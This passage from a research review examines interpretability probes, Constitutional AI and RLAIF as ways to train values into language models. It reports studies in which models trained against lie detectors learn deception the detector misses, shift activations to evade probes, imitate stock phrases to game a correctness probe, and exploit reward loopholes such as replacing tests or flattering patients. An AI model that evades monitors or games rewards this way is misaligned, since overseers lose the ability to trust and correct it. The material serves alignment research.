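Another commenter, Mark Xu, gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle serve any goal, but it is fast because of shortcuts that only help it win. If someone retargeted it to maximise its number of pawns, those shortcuts and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. A retargeted AI might lose out to systems that had kept their original goals. One reply was that an AI general enough to be dangerous could also pursue the new goal adequately, though less efficiently, and that this might be enough if competition were weak.

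Shah's other main objection was that retargeting gains little from imperfect tools. Retargeting needs tools good enough to find both the concept and the search. In AI debate, by contrast, where two systems argue in front of a judge, one debater could use even a crude reading of the other's activations as evidence that the other was planning something harmful. Imperfect tools are also more useful for internal rewards than for retargeting. Prasad and colleagues' probes made many errors, but training on the probes' scores still reduced hallucinations. Wentworth agreed that the main points in dispute were whether a search exists and how useful weak tools are.

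### Pointing with a written text

Developers can also point training at a value by describing it in words, which doesn't require knowing where the model stores the concept. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a way to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful answers. People write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a model applies them in two phases.

In the supervised phase, the model answers prompts, criticises its answers and revises them. Developers then fine-tune the original model on the revised answers. In the reinforcement-learning phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model judges which is better according to the principles. Developers train a preference model on these judgements and use its scores as the reward. This second phase is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

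Developers can use the judge's probabilities to set the difference in reward between two answers. If the judge gives one answer an 80% chance of being better and the other 20%, they can train the preference model to score the first higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Developers don't read the model's activations, so if the model has an internal concept of harm, this method relies on the wording of the principle to activate it.

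Anthropic has continued to develop the method. According to *Constitutional AI Alignment*, the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is about 22,000 words long and gives reasons for many of its decisions. Claude uses the constitution to write training examples and rank possible answers.

The post also warns that a text can point to more than its writers intend. Human writing contains contradictory ideas, and a principle that mentions one side of a dispute may commit the model to that side. The post's main example is the passage on Claude's moral status, which it says relies on a contested philosophical view of consciousness. A capable model that noticed the conflict would have to resolve it for itself, perhaps in a way its developers wouldn't like.

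### One general principle or many specific ones

If a model already represents human values, a very short text should be enough to point to them. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic by comparing specific principles with the general idea of doing what is best for humanity. They worded the general idea in nine ways, such as asking which answer posed "less of an overall threat to humanity", and picked one at random for each judgement.

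The specific principles addressed five traits: a model's tendency to take risks and its stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of its own. The researchers wrote four principles for each trait. They used the same questions, pairs of answers and judge in both conditions, so any difference between the resulting preference models came from the principles.

They then tested whether the preference models scored harmless answers above risky ones on nine related sets of questions. The general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones for some traits. It was weakest on the desire for an identity, where the harmless answer scored higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity.

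A second preference model was trained with the general principle on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits. Although none of these questions targeted ordinary harmful answers, the model recognised such answers better than one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The researchers also used this second model as the reward for reinforcement learning. When the training included human data on helpfulness, crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant almost as harmless as one trained on Anthropic's original, more detailed principles. Without that data, the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps, so the general principle alone wasn't enough to produce all the behavior the developers wanted.

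These results fit the idea of a pointer, since a few sentences had effects well beyond the questions used in training. The general principle worked only with the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. Only the preference models varied in size, while the judge whose labels they learned from always had 175 billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows that smaller preference models learned less from the same labels, but not whether a short text can point to values in a smaller judge. The specific principles also produced a jump in performance between 52 and 175 billion parameters.

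Kundu and colleagues measured what models said and don't claim the models had desires. They also see a "potentially huge problem" in the general principle letting the AI decide what "good for humanity" means. Its interpretation depends on its training data and probably varies with language, culture and era.

### The latent value hypothesis

In RLAIF, a model can learn from its own judgements even though it sometimes writes answers it could recognise as harmful. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes the latent value hypothesis to explain this. According to the hypothesis, training on human writing gives a model directions that represent values, but the model makes little use of them when it writes. Giving the model a principle makes it use these directions when it judges answers, and training on the judgements connects them to its writing.

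Young turns this into mathematics with three assumptions. Each answer has an activation *h*, averaged over its tokens. The directions *v*, *g* and *c* stand for safety, for what the model tends to write and for what the principle activates:

safety of an answer = h · v + noise

log-probability of an answer = h · g + a term that depends only on the prompt

probability of judging answer A better than B = logistic function of (h of A − h of B) · c

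The noise covers everything about safety that the activations don't contain. Training on the judgements with a KL penalty of strength β then has a simple best solution:

new writing direction = g + c / β

Young gives a two-dimensional example with β = 1 and a safety direction of (1, 0). The last column shows how much of the new writing direction, rescaled to length 1, points towards safety. Before training, the figure is 0.10.

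| Principle | Writing direction before | Principle's direction | New writing direction | Part pointing towards safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well chosen | (0.1, 0.995) | (0.95, 0.31) | (1.05, 1.305) | 0.63 |
| Harmful | (0.1, 0.995) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.7, 1.595) | −0.40 |

Young also proves that for a small amount of training

change in average safety ≈ (1 / β) × covariance of (h · c) and (h · v)

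where the covariance is taken over the answers that the original model writes. Safety improves if answers that score well on the principle also tend to be safer.

Training can favour less safe answers even when the principle's direction points partly towards safety. Suppose the principle gives safety a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 0.8, and the model's safer answers happen to be colder. Three answers with (safety, warmth) of (1, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 1) then score −0.3, 0 and 0.3, so training favours the least safe answer.

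The result gives a condition under which RLAIF would help, but it doesn't show that real principles meet that condition. Young argues that they usually do because most training text has nothing to do with values. If only a tenth of the text concerns values, about a tenth of the writing direction points towards safety, whereas a principle about harm activates a direction that points almost entirely towards safety. But Young assumes this claim about the principle, which is the main thing the hypothesis needs to explain.

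### Limits on quality and harmful principles

Under these assumptions, the activations limit how good the result can be. Let ρ be the correlation between an answer's true safety and the best possible reading of it from the activations. Young considers a choice between two answers and finds that even a perfect principle falls short of perfect knowledge by

(1 − ρ) × standard deviation of safety / √π

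If the standard deviation is 10, someone who knew the truth would gain about 5.6 over picking at random. With ρ = 0.8, the best principle gains about 4.5. Neither more judgements from the same model nor a probe on the same activations would make up the difference, because the activations don't contain the missing information. The proof covers a choice between two answers with normally distributed noise. Young says it extends to trained models in general but doesn't give the steps.

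If larger models represent values more accurately, they should be better judges. Young cites an earlier experiment with Google's PaLM 2, in which alignment quality fell by 4% when a smaller version supplied the judgements and by another 11% when an even smaller one did. This fits the theory, but it would also fit almost any other theory in which larger models have better judgement. A more distinctive prediction is that RLAIF should fail for values that were rare or absent in the training text, such as those of a little-documented culture or those that emerged later, so these would still require human feedback. There may also be values that the model represents well but that no prompt wording gets it to use.

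According to the theory, some principles could also make a model worse. Human writing includes texts that endorse manipulation and violence, so a model may represent those norms too. Young's theorem on this point assumes that some text can activate a direction representing such norms. The harm then follows from the covariance result, even if nobody intends it. Young suggests that principles in favour of "authenticity" or "not being preachy" might have this effect, but doesn't test any. Young recommends that developers check how a principle changes behaviour instead of relying on how it reads, and combine several principles so that no single one has too much influence.

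Conflicts between values make the choice of principle harder. If the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are 120° apart, and activations vary equally in every direction, only a 60° range of directions in their plane improves both. Young suggests measuring the actual angle with probes. The theory fails for qualities that a model can have too much of, such as assertiveness, because a push in either direction makes some answers better and others worse.

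Young reports no new experiments, so the support for each claim varies:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Training on judgements moves a model's writing towards the principle's direction | Proved under the three assumptions |
| Safety improves if the principle's scores rise with safety | Proved for small amounts of training |
| Models judge values better than they apply them in writing | Rests on an assumption about what principles activate |
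| Accuracy of the representation limits quality | Proved for a choice between two answers |
| Some principles make models less safe | Proved if a text can activate a harmful direction |
| Values occupy only a few directions | A conjecture that fits earlier findings |

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing. The direction was already present before safety training, which is good evidence that models acquire at least one safety-related direction from ordinary text. This doesn't show that written principles work through that direction, and knowing when to refuse is only a small part of human values.

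### Rewarding a value, prompting for it and checking the prompt

If values are directions in a model's activations, as Young hypothesizes, developers could find one with a probe and include the probe's score in the reward, without using a written principle. Neither Young nor Wentworth reports testing this for human values in general, and Kundu and colleagues didn't use activations. The closest evidence comes from narrower targets, such as the probes for harm and dishonesty that Libon and colleagues trained against. Errors that are tolerable in a probe for a narrow concept could matter more in one meant to represent everything people value.

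Using a text to elicit values has much better experimental support, but only for its effects on behaviour. Kundu and colleagues showed that changing the principles changed the preference model, but the principles may have worked through one direction, many directions, or something that no linear direction captures.

Interpretability could help settle this by checking which concepts a text activates in the model. Researchers could have a model judge the same pairs of answers under several principles, fit a direction to each set of judgements, and compare those directions with a harm direction found from labelled examples. If Young is right, training should improve safety most with the principles whose scores best track harmlessness. Young lists a similar prediction as future work and acknowledges that the theory can't predict from a principle's wording which direction it will activate. Kundu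 and colleagues also call for technical methods to account for how training data shapes a model's interpretation, but neither paper runs such a check. The closest work is *Shifting the Gradient*, which measured how inoculation prompts change activations. Those prompts ask for unwanted traits, so the results don't show what a constitution does.

This kind of check would keep the probe out of the reward. Developers would use activations to choose the text of the principles, then train on the model's judgements as before. Mowshowitz's argument about monitors implies that repeatedly rewriting the principles to satisfy the probe would still put some optimization pressure on it.

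## Whether the concept found is the one that was meant

Every method described so far starts with a search for a concept, and training then reinforces whatever was found. If a probe labelled "truth" responds to something else, training has the wrong target from the first update, even if the model never learns to evade the probe.

The search can go wrong in four ways. The probe may detect something that accompanies the concept in the examples but can occur without it. The direction may predict a behaviour without causing it. A feature may be mislabelled. Or the probe may correctly detect the model's own concept, but that concept may be mistaken, so training rewards the model's confident errors as if they were true.

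### Probes that read a correlate

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception. They had three models answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and in the role of someone who denies basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated true answers from false ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed role-play instructions and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the instructions. When they put both answers after the same role-play instructions, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Since this is below 0.5, the probe usually ranked the false answer as more truthful than the true one.

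The researchers tested what the probes were detecting with three sets of questions, each separating truth from a suspected correlate. In the first set, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. In the second, examples in the prompt made the false answer more likely than the true one. In the third, the model played a character who privately believed the false answer.

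| What the probe's training examples contrasted | Same role-play instructions | False answer more likely | Character believes false answer | False answer follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
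| True and false facts, including some where the prompt demands the false answer | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe in the third row looks reliable until truth conflicts with an instruction. A developer who rewarded its "truth" score would teach the model to follow the instruction and give the wrong answer. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training examples for their own probe, in the last row, to remove these correlates, so its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising. Its result on the role-play answers is better evidence, because its training data included none.

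*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), an independent single-author study, found a related problem in Google's Gemma 3 models. Kumar instructed the models to answer factual questions falsely, but 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct. Probes on two of the models detected these correct answers just as well as the real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. The probes may have detected an intention to deceive, or only the presence of an instruction to lie.

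The largest model's probe also scored only 0.147 on a different kind of deception, in which the model's answer contradicted its estimated belief. The same probe performed at chance when the style of the text changed, for example to slang or sarcasm. When Kumar added four styles to the training examples, the average AUROC on four other styles rose to 0.983. More varied examples can therefore stop a probe from relying on a correlate such as style, but only if someone thinks to vary that correlate.

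### Why the best detector may be the wrong direction

A probe can also detect the right concept and still give the wrong direction for changing it. In the earlier example with four texts, the best probe had weights (1, −1), while activations changed with harm along (3, 1). Fel and colleagues explain how the two are related when the probe is fitted by least squares:

difference of means ∝ covariance of the activations × probe weights

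The covariance measures how much each number varies and how strongly the numbers vary together. For the four texts, it is a matrix with rows (6.25, 4.75) and (4.75, 4.25). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as (3, 1). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes the same relationship independently of Goodfire.

Suppose a model bases a decision on the sum of the two numbers, so its weights are (1, 1). These weights have no component along the probe's direction, (1, −1), so a penalty on reliance along that direction would be zero. But the average harmful text still scores 3 + 1 = 4 points higher than the average harmless one, so the model would rely on harm without being penalized for it.

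Fel and colleagues saw this effect in their bird classifier. They penalised the classifier's reliance on a range of directions, from the one that best detected the background to the difference of means and beyond. With the best detector, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was only 61 to 63%. Accuracy rose quickly as the direction moved towards the difference of means, and levelled off there. For sparse autoencoders, they recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder's direction to constrain it.

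Even a difference of means only describes how activations change with a concept, and later layers may not use that change. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compared the direction that best detected a behaviour with the one that best controlled it. The angle between them was near 0° for the format of an answer but about 83° for hallucination. At 83°, a step along the detecting direction moves the activation only about 12% as far along the controlling one.

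*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar failure for conflicting instructions. When the researchers steered with the direction that best separated the cases, it had little of the intended effect and caused refusals and repetition. An average of several probes worked much better, although each probe was also a detector. So researchers cannot tell from a direction's accuracy alone whether it controls a behaviour.

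The same direction may work for both detecting a concept and steering the model. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. These probes steered much better than ordinary ones, and their median accuracy at detecting concepts was only slightly lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8%.

How much a causal link matters depends on how developers use the probe. Steering, reliance penalties and gradients through the score all act on the direction itself, so if the direction doesn't influence the output, they can change the direction without changing the behaviour. A detached score only ranks finished text, so it can help without a causal link if it still correlates with the behaviour in the text that training produces. This may be why Prasad and colleagues could reduce hallucinations with a detached score.

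### Features with the wrong name

Before a developer can choose which of a sparse autoencoder's features to reward or penalise, someone has to name them. In a study of chest X-rays, Fel and colleagues gave this job to two language-model agents. The researchers wanted to stop a classifier from recognising a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. Each agent examined the same 120 features by looking at the five images on which each feature was strongest.

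One agent, whose instructions described the chest drain, selected 24 features. Another, whose instructions described misleading cues only in general terms, selected 38. Of the 44 features selected by at least one agent, 18 were selected by both. Some disagreement is reasonable because the instructions differed, but it shows how much the choice of features can depend on what the labeller is looking for.

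A causal test doesn't settle whether the name given to a concept is right. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem. The probe needed fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which they called "value neurons". They also identified "dopamine neurons", which respond when a reasoning step makes success more or less likely than expected. Both names come from an analogy with the brain.

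Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tested. When they zeroed random neurons instead, it was 74.6%. Removing the value neurons from one of these layers barely affected the recall of facts. So the neurons matter for reasoning, but accuracy would also fall if they carried information other than value that reasoning needs. The researchers call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

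*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, studied small models trained on sentiment scores or preference data. It defined "learned feedback patterns" as the changes in activations that helped a model do well on this feedback. The researchers used probes to estimate the feedback implied by a model's activations and compared this with the real feedback. If people rated "precious" as positive but the activations implied a negative rating, the model had learned something different from what the raters meant.

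To check the probes, Marks and colleagues had GPT-4 describe sparse-autoencoder features and decide which were relevant to the training task. They then compared the relevant features with those the probes associated with positive feedback. This check can reveal a disagreement, but it depends on GPT-4's descriptions being right.

### When the model itself is wrong

A lie detector compares what a model writes with what it believes, and the belief may be false. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They discarded questions the assistant answered incorrectly, because they wanted to know whether probes could recover knowledge the model had. Their results therefore don't show how the probes handle the model's sincere mistakes.

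Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and believes all of them, but 100 are false. If the reward came from a perfect probe for the model's beliefs, all 1,000 answers would earn it in full. If the model instead wrote the correct answer to one of the 100 questions it got wrong, it would lose the reward for contradicting its own belief. Training on this reward could make the model more honest while making its mistakes harder to correct.

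Labels from outside the model can help. Prasad and colleagues fitted their probes to web search results, so the probes could learn which of Gemma's claims tended to be false, whether or not Gemma believed them. But this works only if the activations contain some sign of the error, such as uncertainty. If a model represents a false belief exactly as it does a well-known fact, no probe on those activations can distinguish the two.

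### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

Even a probe for the right concept can apply most of its penalties to harmless text. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful, and a probe catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, would be correct.

| Harmful outputs per 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
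|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |

As a successful penalty makes the behaviour rarer, a larger share of the alarms are false, so the penalty increasingly falls on harmless text. AUROC doesn't reflect this change because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of outputs are harmful, the false-alarm rate must fall from 5% to just under 1%. Prasad and colleagues had an easier task because about 23% of Gemma's original claims were unsupported.

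The penalty can still be useful despite these false alarms. Each harmful output is 19 times as likely to be penalized as a harmless one, so on average training discourages harm. The side effects depend on what the false alarms have in common. Randomly scattered ones mostly add noise, but if they fall mainly on medical answers, training also discourages the model from discussing medicine.

### A robot whose reward rose without its success

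*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested sparse-autoencoder features as rewards for the robot-control model Octo-Base. The features seemed promising because they varied with the task and its stages and, in a small pilot, were associated with success.

The researchers then generated several possible sequences of actions and chose those with the highest feature reward. This raised the reward well above that of random choices, but it didn't help the robot complete its tasks. In four test episodes, the original model succeeded every time and the researchers' own sampling procedure succeeded three times. Choosing by the features succeeded once, as did choosing at random and choosing by randomly selected features.

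Four episodes are too few to show that the features made the robot worse. But the researchers never changed the model's weights, so evasion learned in training can't explain the result. The features were associated with success but weren't a good guide to which action to take.

### A correctness probe used as a reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project report for a Stanford course, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Countdown number game, using a program to check its answers. They then fitted a linear probe that predicted from the end of the model's reasoning whether its next answer would be correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98.

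Using the probe to pick the highest-scoring of 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect beyond that of a random direction.

The students next used the probe's prediction as the only reward. After 100 updates, the average prediction rose from 0.45 to 0.99, but accuracy, as measured by the checking program, fell from 57% to 32%. Detaching the score so that no gradient passed through it did not prevent this failure.

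A second run, which began with a less accurate model, shows that the probe had learned to recognise the style of a correct solution, which the model then learned to imitate. The students counted seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "step by step" and "verified". After training with the checking program, 15% of the model's answers contained at least three kinds, and the phrases were moderately correlated with correctness. After training on the probe, every answer contained at least three kinds, and the correlation had almost disappeared. The students suggest fitting the probe to solutions rewritten in a neutral style, but they didn't test this.

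They tested two ways of limiting the probe's influence. In one, they multiplied its prediction by the program's score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. In the other, they used the probe to select four of every eight rollouts for training, and the program still supplied the reward. Accuracy didn't collapse in either case, but the small improvements over ordinary training were not statistically significant in the more cautious analysis.

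Yeung and Ramaswamy also argue that the probe would be safe as a baseline, for the same reason as in POISE. They wrote the code for this version but never ran the comparison, so the argument is still only theoretical. All their experiments that used the probe in training were on one small model and one task.

### Checks before training

Before using a direction in training, researchers can test whether it affects the model by adding it to the activations or removing it. They should compare its effect with that of random directions, since any large enough change can disrupt a model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) scales each random direction so that it changes the activation by the same amount as the chosen one. One direction may still disturb the model more than another, so *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares directions at strengths that have the same average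 effect, measured by KL divergence, on the model's predictions for neutral text.

In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a direction for correctness passed such a test. The researchers found it using 200 questions and steered with it on 617 others. Going from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive raised accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and one at right angles to the correctness direction lowered it by 0.3. Random controls can matter a great deal. When Fel and colleagues tested directions for sycophancy, even a random one changed the model's behaviour substantially.

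Researchers should also test the probe on unfamiliar topics, styles and tasks, using examples that separate the concept from its likely correlates. Some of these should be questions that the model gets wrong, to check whether the probe rewards mistaken beliefs. To estimate the share of false alarms, they need a sample in which the behaviour is about as common as it will be during training. They should then examine what the false alarms have in common. For features from a sparse autoencoder, they can check whether the proposed name predicts how strongly the feature activates on new examples, including ones where it activates weakly.

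Finally, researchers can have the model generate many answers, select those with the highest scores, and check with a trusted measure whether those answers are better. The robot features failed this test before anyone used them in training. The Stanford probe passed it but failed as a reward, because training produced answers unlike those it had ranked correctly.

Even before training begins, a probe that passes a fixed set of tests may not be detecting the intended concept. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for correlates. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when they put true and false answers after the same role-play instructions. They concluded that the probe was probably detecting another correlate they hadn't identified.

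## Whether training changes the behaviour or only the reading

Even if a probe detects the intended concept when training begins, penalising its score can have several results. The model may stop misbehaving. It may keep misbehaving in text that the probe scores as harmless, or its activations may change so that the probe no longer responds to the same text. It may also avoid the penalty by giving up on the task. The penalty falls in every case, so researchers need a separate measure of behaviour to find out which has happened.

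### Lie detectors in preference training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a probe that helps label training data. They built a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, an app's assistant learns from its prompt that the app recommended unsuitable content to underage users. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

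The experiment simulates a developer who can afford only a few careful labellers. Cheaper labellers usually prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them to it. The developer pays for careful labels on 5% of the examples, fits a linear probe to them and runs it on the rest. A careful labeller then reviews every answer the probe flags. An undetected lie is worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Labellers choose between two answers with probabilities proportional to exp(value), so they prefer an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. For a detected lie the formula gives about 12%, although the paper's figure is 5%.

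These values favour lies that the detector misses, but they don't favour lying in general. If the detector catches a share *t* of all lies, the average lie is worth

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

The average lie is worth less than the truth whenever *t*, the share of lies the detector catches, is above one third. If the detector catches 65% of lies, the average lie is worth 0.05. A model can then gain from lying only by learning which lies the detector misses.

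Models trained with reinforcement learning did learn this. Cundy and Gleave used GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. The results changed sharply with a better detector:

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector | Deceptive answers after training |
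|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Training with the best of these detectors made the model more honest, but training with the worst produced a far more deceptive model that almost always passed the detector.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the same labels but kept the rate of deception below 25% for realistic detectors, probably because it explores less. DPO learns from one fixed pair of answers per prompt, while GRPO generates eight answers and scores them with a reward model trained on the labels. When the reward model received more exact information about which lies the detector had caught, GRPO needed a more accurate detector to produce honest answers, so a detector that is good enough for one learner may fail with a more capable one.

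The weight of the KL penalty, β, also affected how often the model deceived. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a β below 0.05 led to undetected deception in about 90% of answers, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference.

To catch more than 99% of lies, this detector also had to flag more than 10% of truthful answers. In the main design, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review. The researchers also tried penalising every flagged answer without a review. This would save 48,600 reviews for 60,000 pairs of answers if the detector caught 80% of lies and flagged 1% of truthful answers. In preliminary runs, it worked about as well as the main design at moderate catch rates, but deception rose again when the catch rate exceeded 90% and false alarms became common.

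The study used one data set and simulated labellers, and the model already had some training in honesty. As with Wehner and Fritz's preference labels, the detector scored answers only before training, so all the evasion was in the text.

### Deception probes in reinforcement learning

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Cundy, Gleave and colleagues applied deception probes during reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. They used the probe's score both as a penalty on the reward and as a loss term with a gradient through the score. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes honesty and evasion as possible outcomes of this training.

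It makes sense that honesty emerged when the probe penalty and the KL penalty were both strong. A strong probe penalty outweighs the reward from detected cheating, but it also increases the gain from cheating undetected. A strong KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from the original model, on which the probe was accurate.

To separate evasion in the text from evasion in the activations, Taufeeque and colleagues measured representation drift. They scored the same text twice, once from the trained model's activations and once from the original model's:

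representation drift = score from trained model − score from original model

Suppose the probe scores a dishonest answer at 0.70 when the original model reads it and 0.45 when the trained model reads it. The text is the same, so the drift of −0.25 must come from a change in the activations. If the score is 0.20 with both models, there is no drift, and the trained model has produced a dishonest answer that the probe would have missed even before training.

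Wong and colleagues report that Taufeeque and colleagues saw representations shift when training sent a gradient through the probe's score, but did not find that a penalty on the reward was enough to cause this. This is to be expected, because when no gradient passes through the score, all that remains is the part of the gradient that changes which texts the model writes.

### Probes that follow the model

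Sending a gradient through the score should therefore make evasion easiest, yet *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports substantial improvements in behaviour with this method. Libon and colleagues used the hinge loss given earlier, which reaches zero at a score of −1. In some runs they added up the losses from several probes. A token that scores −2, −0.5 and 0.3 on three probes contributes 0 + 0.5 + 1.3 = 1.8, and its loss reaches zero only when all three scores are −1 or lower.

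For harmfulness, they trained two models that already complied with dangerous requests: an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from which they had removed the tendency to refuse, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model without built-in moderation. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores how much an answer helps with a harmful request. Only continuously updated probes reduced harmful answers substantially. With frozen probes, the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 even when the probe loss had fallen to zero. Updating the probes left performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following close to the original.

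The probe's direction turned by up to about 90° during training as the updates followed the model's changing activations. At 90°, the new direction has no component along the original, which helps explain why updating mattered so much. Fitting a new probe from scratch after every step worked about as well as updating the old one.

In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. When told in one prompt to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote it and invented evidence, while a trained model objected that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

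| Probes used in training, all continuously updated | MASK honesty score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| Sixteen non-linear probes | 0.70 |
| Several linear probes | 0.75 |

With only 100 prompts, the differences between the trained models could be due to chance. The gain over the original model is larger, but Libon and colleagues also used MASK to choose the best checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), which tends to inflate the score.

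Probe training and DPO were compared on Mistral using the same pairs of harmful and harmless answers. With smaller numbers of pairs, probe training achieved a better balance between low harmfulness and general ability. With 5,000 pairs, the two methods were comparable. The probe-trained Mistral models also resisted two attacks better than the DPO model. One attack searches automatically for a string of tokens that makes the model comply, and the other supplies the start of the model's answer. On the modified Llama model, DPO did best against the first attack, while probe training did better against the second.

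### Harmless but unhelpful answers

The harmfulness models rarely learned to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the checkpoints that Libon and colleagues selected. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model produced a recipe for chicken fajitas, with the explanation that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish. Other responses looked compliant but contained nothing usable, or broke down into repetition. Broken text was especially common with Mistral.

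These answers are a real change in behaviour, since they no longer contain the harmful information. But they aren't what a developer would want, and the harmfulness score falls whether the model refuses sensibly or gives a broken answer. The probe loss penalises harmful activations without specifying a good reply, whereas DPO gives the model an example of a better answer in every pair.

The odd replies may also explain why the continuously updated models seemed to withstand removal of the refusal direction. Removing it raised an ordinary Llama model's StrongREJECT score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the continuously updated models' scores by only −0.03 to +0.07. These models hardly ever refused before the direction was removed, so there was little refusal to remove.

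In the honesty runs, however, the trained Qwen model's answers stayed coherent and relevant, perhaps because correcting a false premise was enough to score well on the probe, and the model could already do that before training.

### What new probes could still read

Libon and colleagues also fitted new linear probes to the trained models. On held-out examples, the probes' AUROC for harmfulness was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Training had therefore moved the concepts' representations without making them unreadable, even in the models that evaded frozen probes.

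Results on other kinds of text were mostly similar. The main exception was MASK, where probes were already poor at detecting dishonesty in the original model, with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.72 or 0.69 after training. In the runs that fitted a new probe from scratch after every update, harmfulness also became harder for probes to detect in some later layers.

These figures are evidence against Nanda's expectation that repeatedly updating a probe would push a concept into a form that no probe could read. But his concern was about continued training, and the harmfulness runs lasted only 50 updates and the honesty runs only 30. The main test also shows only that a new probe can recognise harm in labelled texts from existing data sets. The probe might still miss some harmful answers written by the trained model.

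### Three tasks with a loophole

Wong and colleagues ran much longer training on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. They built three tasks in which the model learned to exploit a loophole without prompting or fine-tuning to encourage it. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which matters because the same training setup can produce a model that cheats in one run but not in another.

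| Task | What the reward was meant to encourage | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Programs that pass a set of tests | The model can replace the tests |
| Medical chat | Answers that agree with a physician | Agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns half the reward |
| Biography | Detailed, accurate and well-written paragraphs | Detail counts double, whether or not it is true |

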